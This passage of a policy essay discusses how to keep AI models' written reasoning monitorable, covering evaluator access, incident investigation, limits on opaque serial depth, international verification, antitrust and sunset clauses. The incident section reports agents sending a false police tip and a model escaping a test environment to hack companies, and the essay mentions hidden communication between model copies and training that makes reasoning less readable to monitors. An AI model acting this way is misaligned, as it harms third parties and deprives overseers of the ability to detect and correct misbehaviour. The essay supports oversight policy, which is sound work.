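It also has to specify what kind of access evaluators get. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI tested Astra, the interface for ordinary users often failed to provide summaries of the model's reasoning, with up to 80 per cent missing on long simulated cyber tasks. An evaluator who depends on such summaries could lose most of the evidence even if the developer never formally refuses anything.

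The best argument against disclosure is that it may damage what it is meant to protect. The Forum does not recommend publishing raw reasoning, because public pressure could lead developers to sanitise it. Limiting access to a few qualified evaluators largely addresses this risk. A bigger limitation is that reporting does not constrain developers. Davies and Bearman count this as an advantage because it makes disclosure easy and acceptable, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could report a steep decline and continue anyway.

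### Accountability after an incident

In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) object to AI that can't be monitored because it undermines accountability. They say advances in capability cannot come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI. They cite the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic agents that sent a false tip to a real police department, and a Gemini model that broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies.

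After incidents like these, investigators want to know whether the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions, misunderstood them, or did what somebody had told it to. The same log of actions can fit all three explanations, and each calls for a different remedy. Being able to read the agent's reasoning often helps investigators tell them apart.

A court could avoid having to determine what an agent was thinking by making its developer pay for any harm it causes. Victims would get compensation without anyone reading a chain of thought. But to prevent another incident, the developer would still need to know why the first one happened.

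Liability could also change developers' incentives. Courts might, for example, presume the worst about a developer that cannot produce a readable record. If that lowered the expected payoff from dropping the safeguard by 2, dropping it in the first game would be worse by 1 than keeping it, whatever the rival did, and the dilemma would disappear. But developers might then want reasoning that reads well in court, and training models to produce it would make the text less informative, just as training against a monitor does.

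### Limits on architecture

The verified reports on architecture that Redwood Research proposes would also cover hidden communication between copies of a model. A government could go further and cap opaque serial depth, the length of computation a model can do without a readable step. The cap would prevent the most abrupt kind of loss, in which a single design decision removes a model's need to reason in text.

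If Pachocki's figure is right, a limit of twice GPT-4's depth would not have prevented the decline in Astra. The limit would have allowed the model, even though its no-CoT capability was more than eight times Sol's. Regulators could instead limit how hard a task a model may solve without writing out its reasoning, which would cover every cause of decline. But this ability rises with better pretraining, so the rule would gradually become a limit on general capability, and companies would fight it much harder than a depth limit.

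An auditor could verify depth without exposing many secrets by inspecting the design on the company's premises and publishing only the depth, a single number that would not be enough for a rival to copy the design. The auditor would also need a fingerprint of the model's weights and code to check that the company later deploys the same system. Some information would still leak. If a company reported greater depth together with a jump in performance, its rivals would learn which idea to try.

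Raw reasoning is more sensitive than a depth figure because rivals could train their own models on it. Auditors could also read it on the premises, but they would need enough time and computing power to examine more than a sample.

### Developers outside the agreement

National rules leave out foreign developers, and Davies and Bearman discuss the coordination problem only among American developers. A developer outside the rules that drops the safeguard can attract customers and remove the penalty the next company would face for doing the same. Cooperation in an assurance game can then break down. Pachocki wants companies' safety commitments to become widely mandated requirements for continued development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until then, Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

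An international agreement would be hard to verify, because foreign governments cannot intercept a model's reasoning the way the United States once intercepted Soviet missile telemetry. Open-weight models are the easiest to check, since anyone who downloads one can examine its architecture and read everything it writes. Closed models are harder to check, and models that a company uses only internally are harder still. American companies would therefore have to open up more than foreign developers who publish their weights.

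An agreement does not have to include everyone from the start. A developer well behind the frontier adds less to the worst risks, so leaving it out for a year or two may be tolerable. The exemption would have to end when its models reached a stated capability, or the agreement would reward countries for staying out.

### Antitrust law

Rivals that agree not to use a more efficient design risk breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements that reduce competition. Customers could object that an agreement to keep models' reasoning readable denied them a faster or cheaper model.

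Good intentions would not be a complete defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Courts are usually more lenient towards technical standards that companies are free to ignore, although that freedom also makes the standards weaker. This leniency may be one reason the Forum leaves so much to each member's judgement.

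Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance that, for example, lets companies publish their monitorability results and agree on how to measure them, as long as each decides separately what to build. Guidance would be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma developers need a binding rule. Legislation is the safest source of one, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

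### Laws that outlast the tool

Supporters of monitoring disagree about whether to build rules around it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in September that coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique was a bad strategy. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early when nothing can replace it. Both points can be right, since it may make sense to protect a tool for two years without writing it into permanent law.

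If a law still requires written reasoning once models can work without it, developers will bear the burden of producing text that reveals little about how the model works. Officials may also keep trusting the text because the law requires it. Legislators can limit this risk with a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless they renew it, or a review clause, which requires someone to reconsider it. SB 53 has a review clause. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can change them.

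A sunset clause can also end a rule that still works. The US ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew it. Suppose readable reasoning has a 70 per cent chance of still being useful on the expiry date. Suppose also that legislators would let a useful rule expire 40 per cent of the time and renew a useless one 10 per cent of the time. A sunset clause then has a 28 per cent chance of ending a useful rule and a 3 per cent chance of keeping a useless one. Without the clause, a useful rule survives, but if legislators repeal useless rules only 20 per cent of the time, there is a 24 per cent chance of keeping a useless one.

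On these numbers, the sunset clause is better only if keeping a useless rule does at least a third more harm than losing a useful one. For readable reasoning, it seems more likely that losing a useful rule does more harm, because developers may be unable to restore readability after switching architectures. The rule should therefore continue by default, and a regulator should have the power to end it once tests show that reading the reasoning no longer helps monitors. The Forum prefers readable architectures "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight", but it leaves developers to judge when they have met that condition.

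A lab's internal safety claims need the opposite default, because the lab has to be more careful when a claim lapses but can be less careful when a legal duty does.

Legislators could also put the goal in a permanent law and the tool in a temporary regulation under it. The law would require developers to show that they can detect serious misbehaviour, and the regulation would require readable reasoning as one way of doing so. The regulator would review the regulation every year and after any release that sharply changed the indicators. If readable reasoning stopped working, the regulation would end, but developers would still have to either show that they could detect serious misbehaviour another way or restrict what their models were allowed to do.
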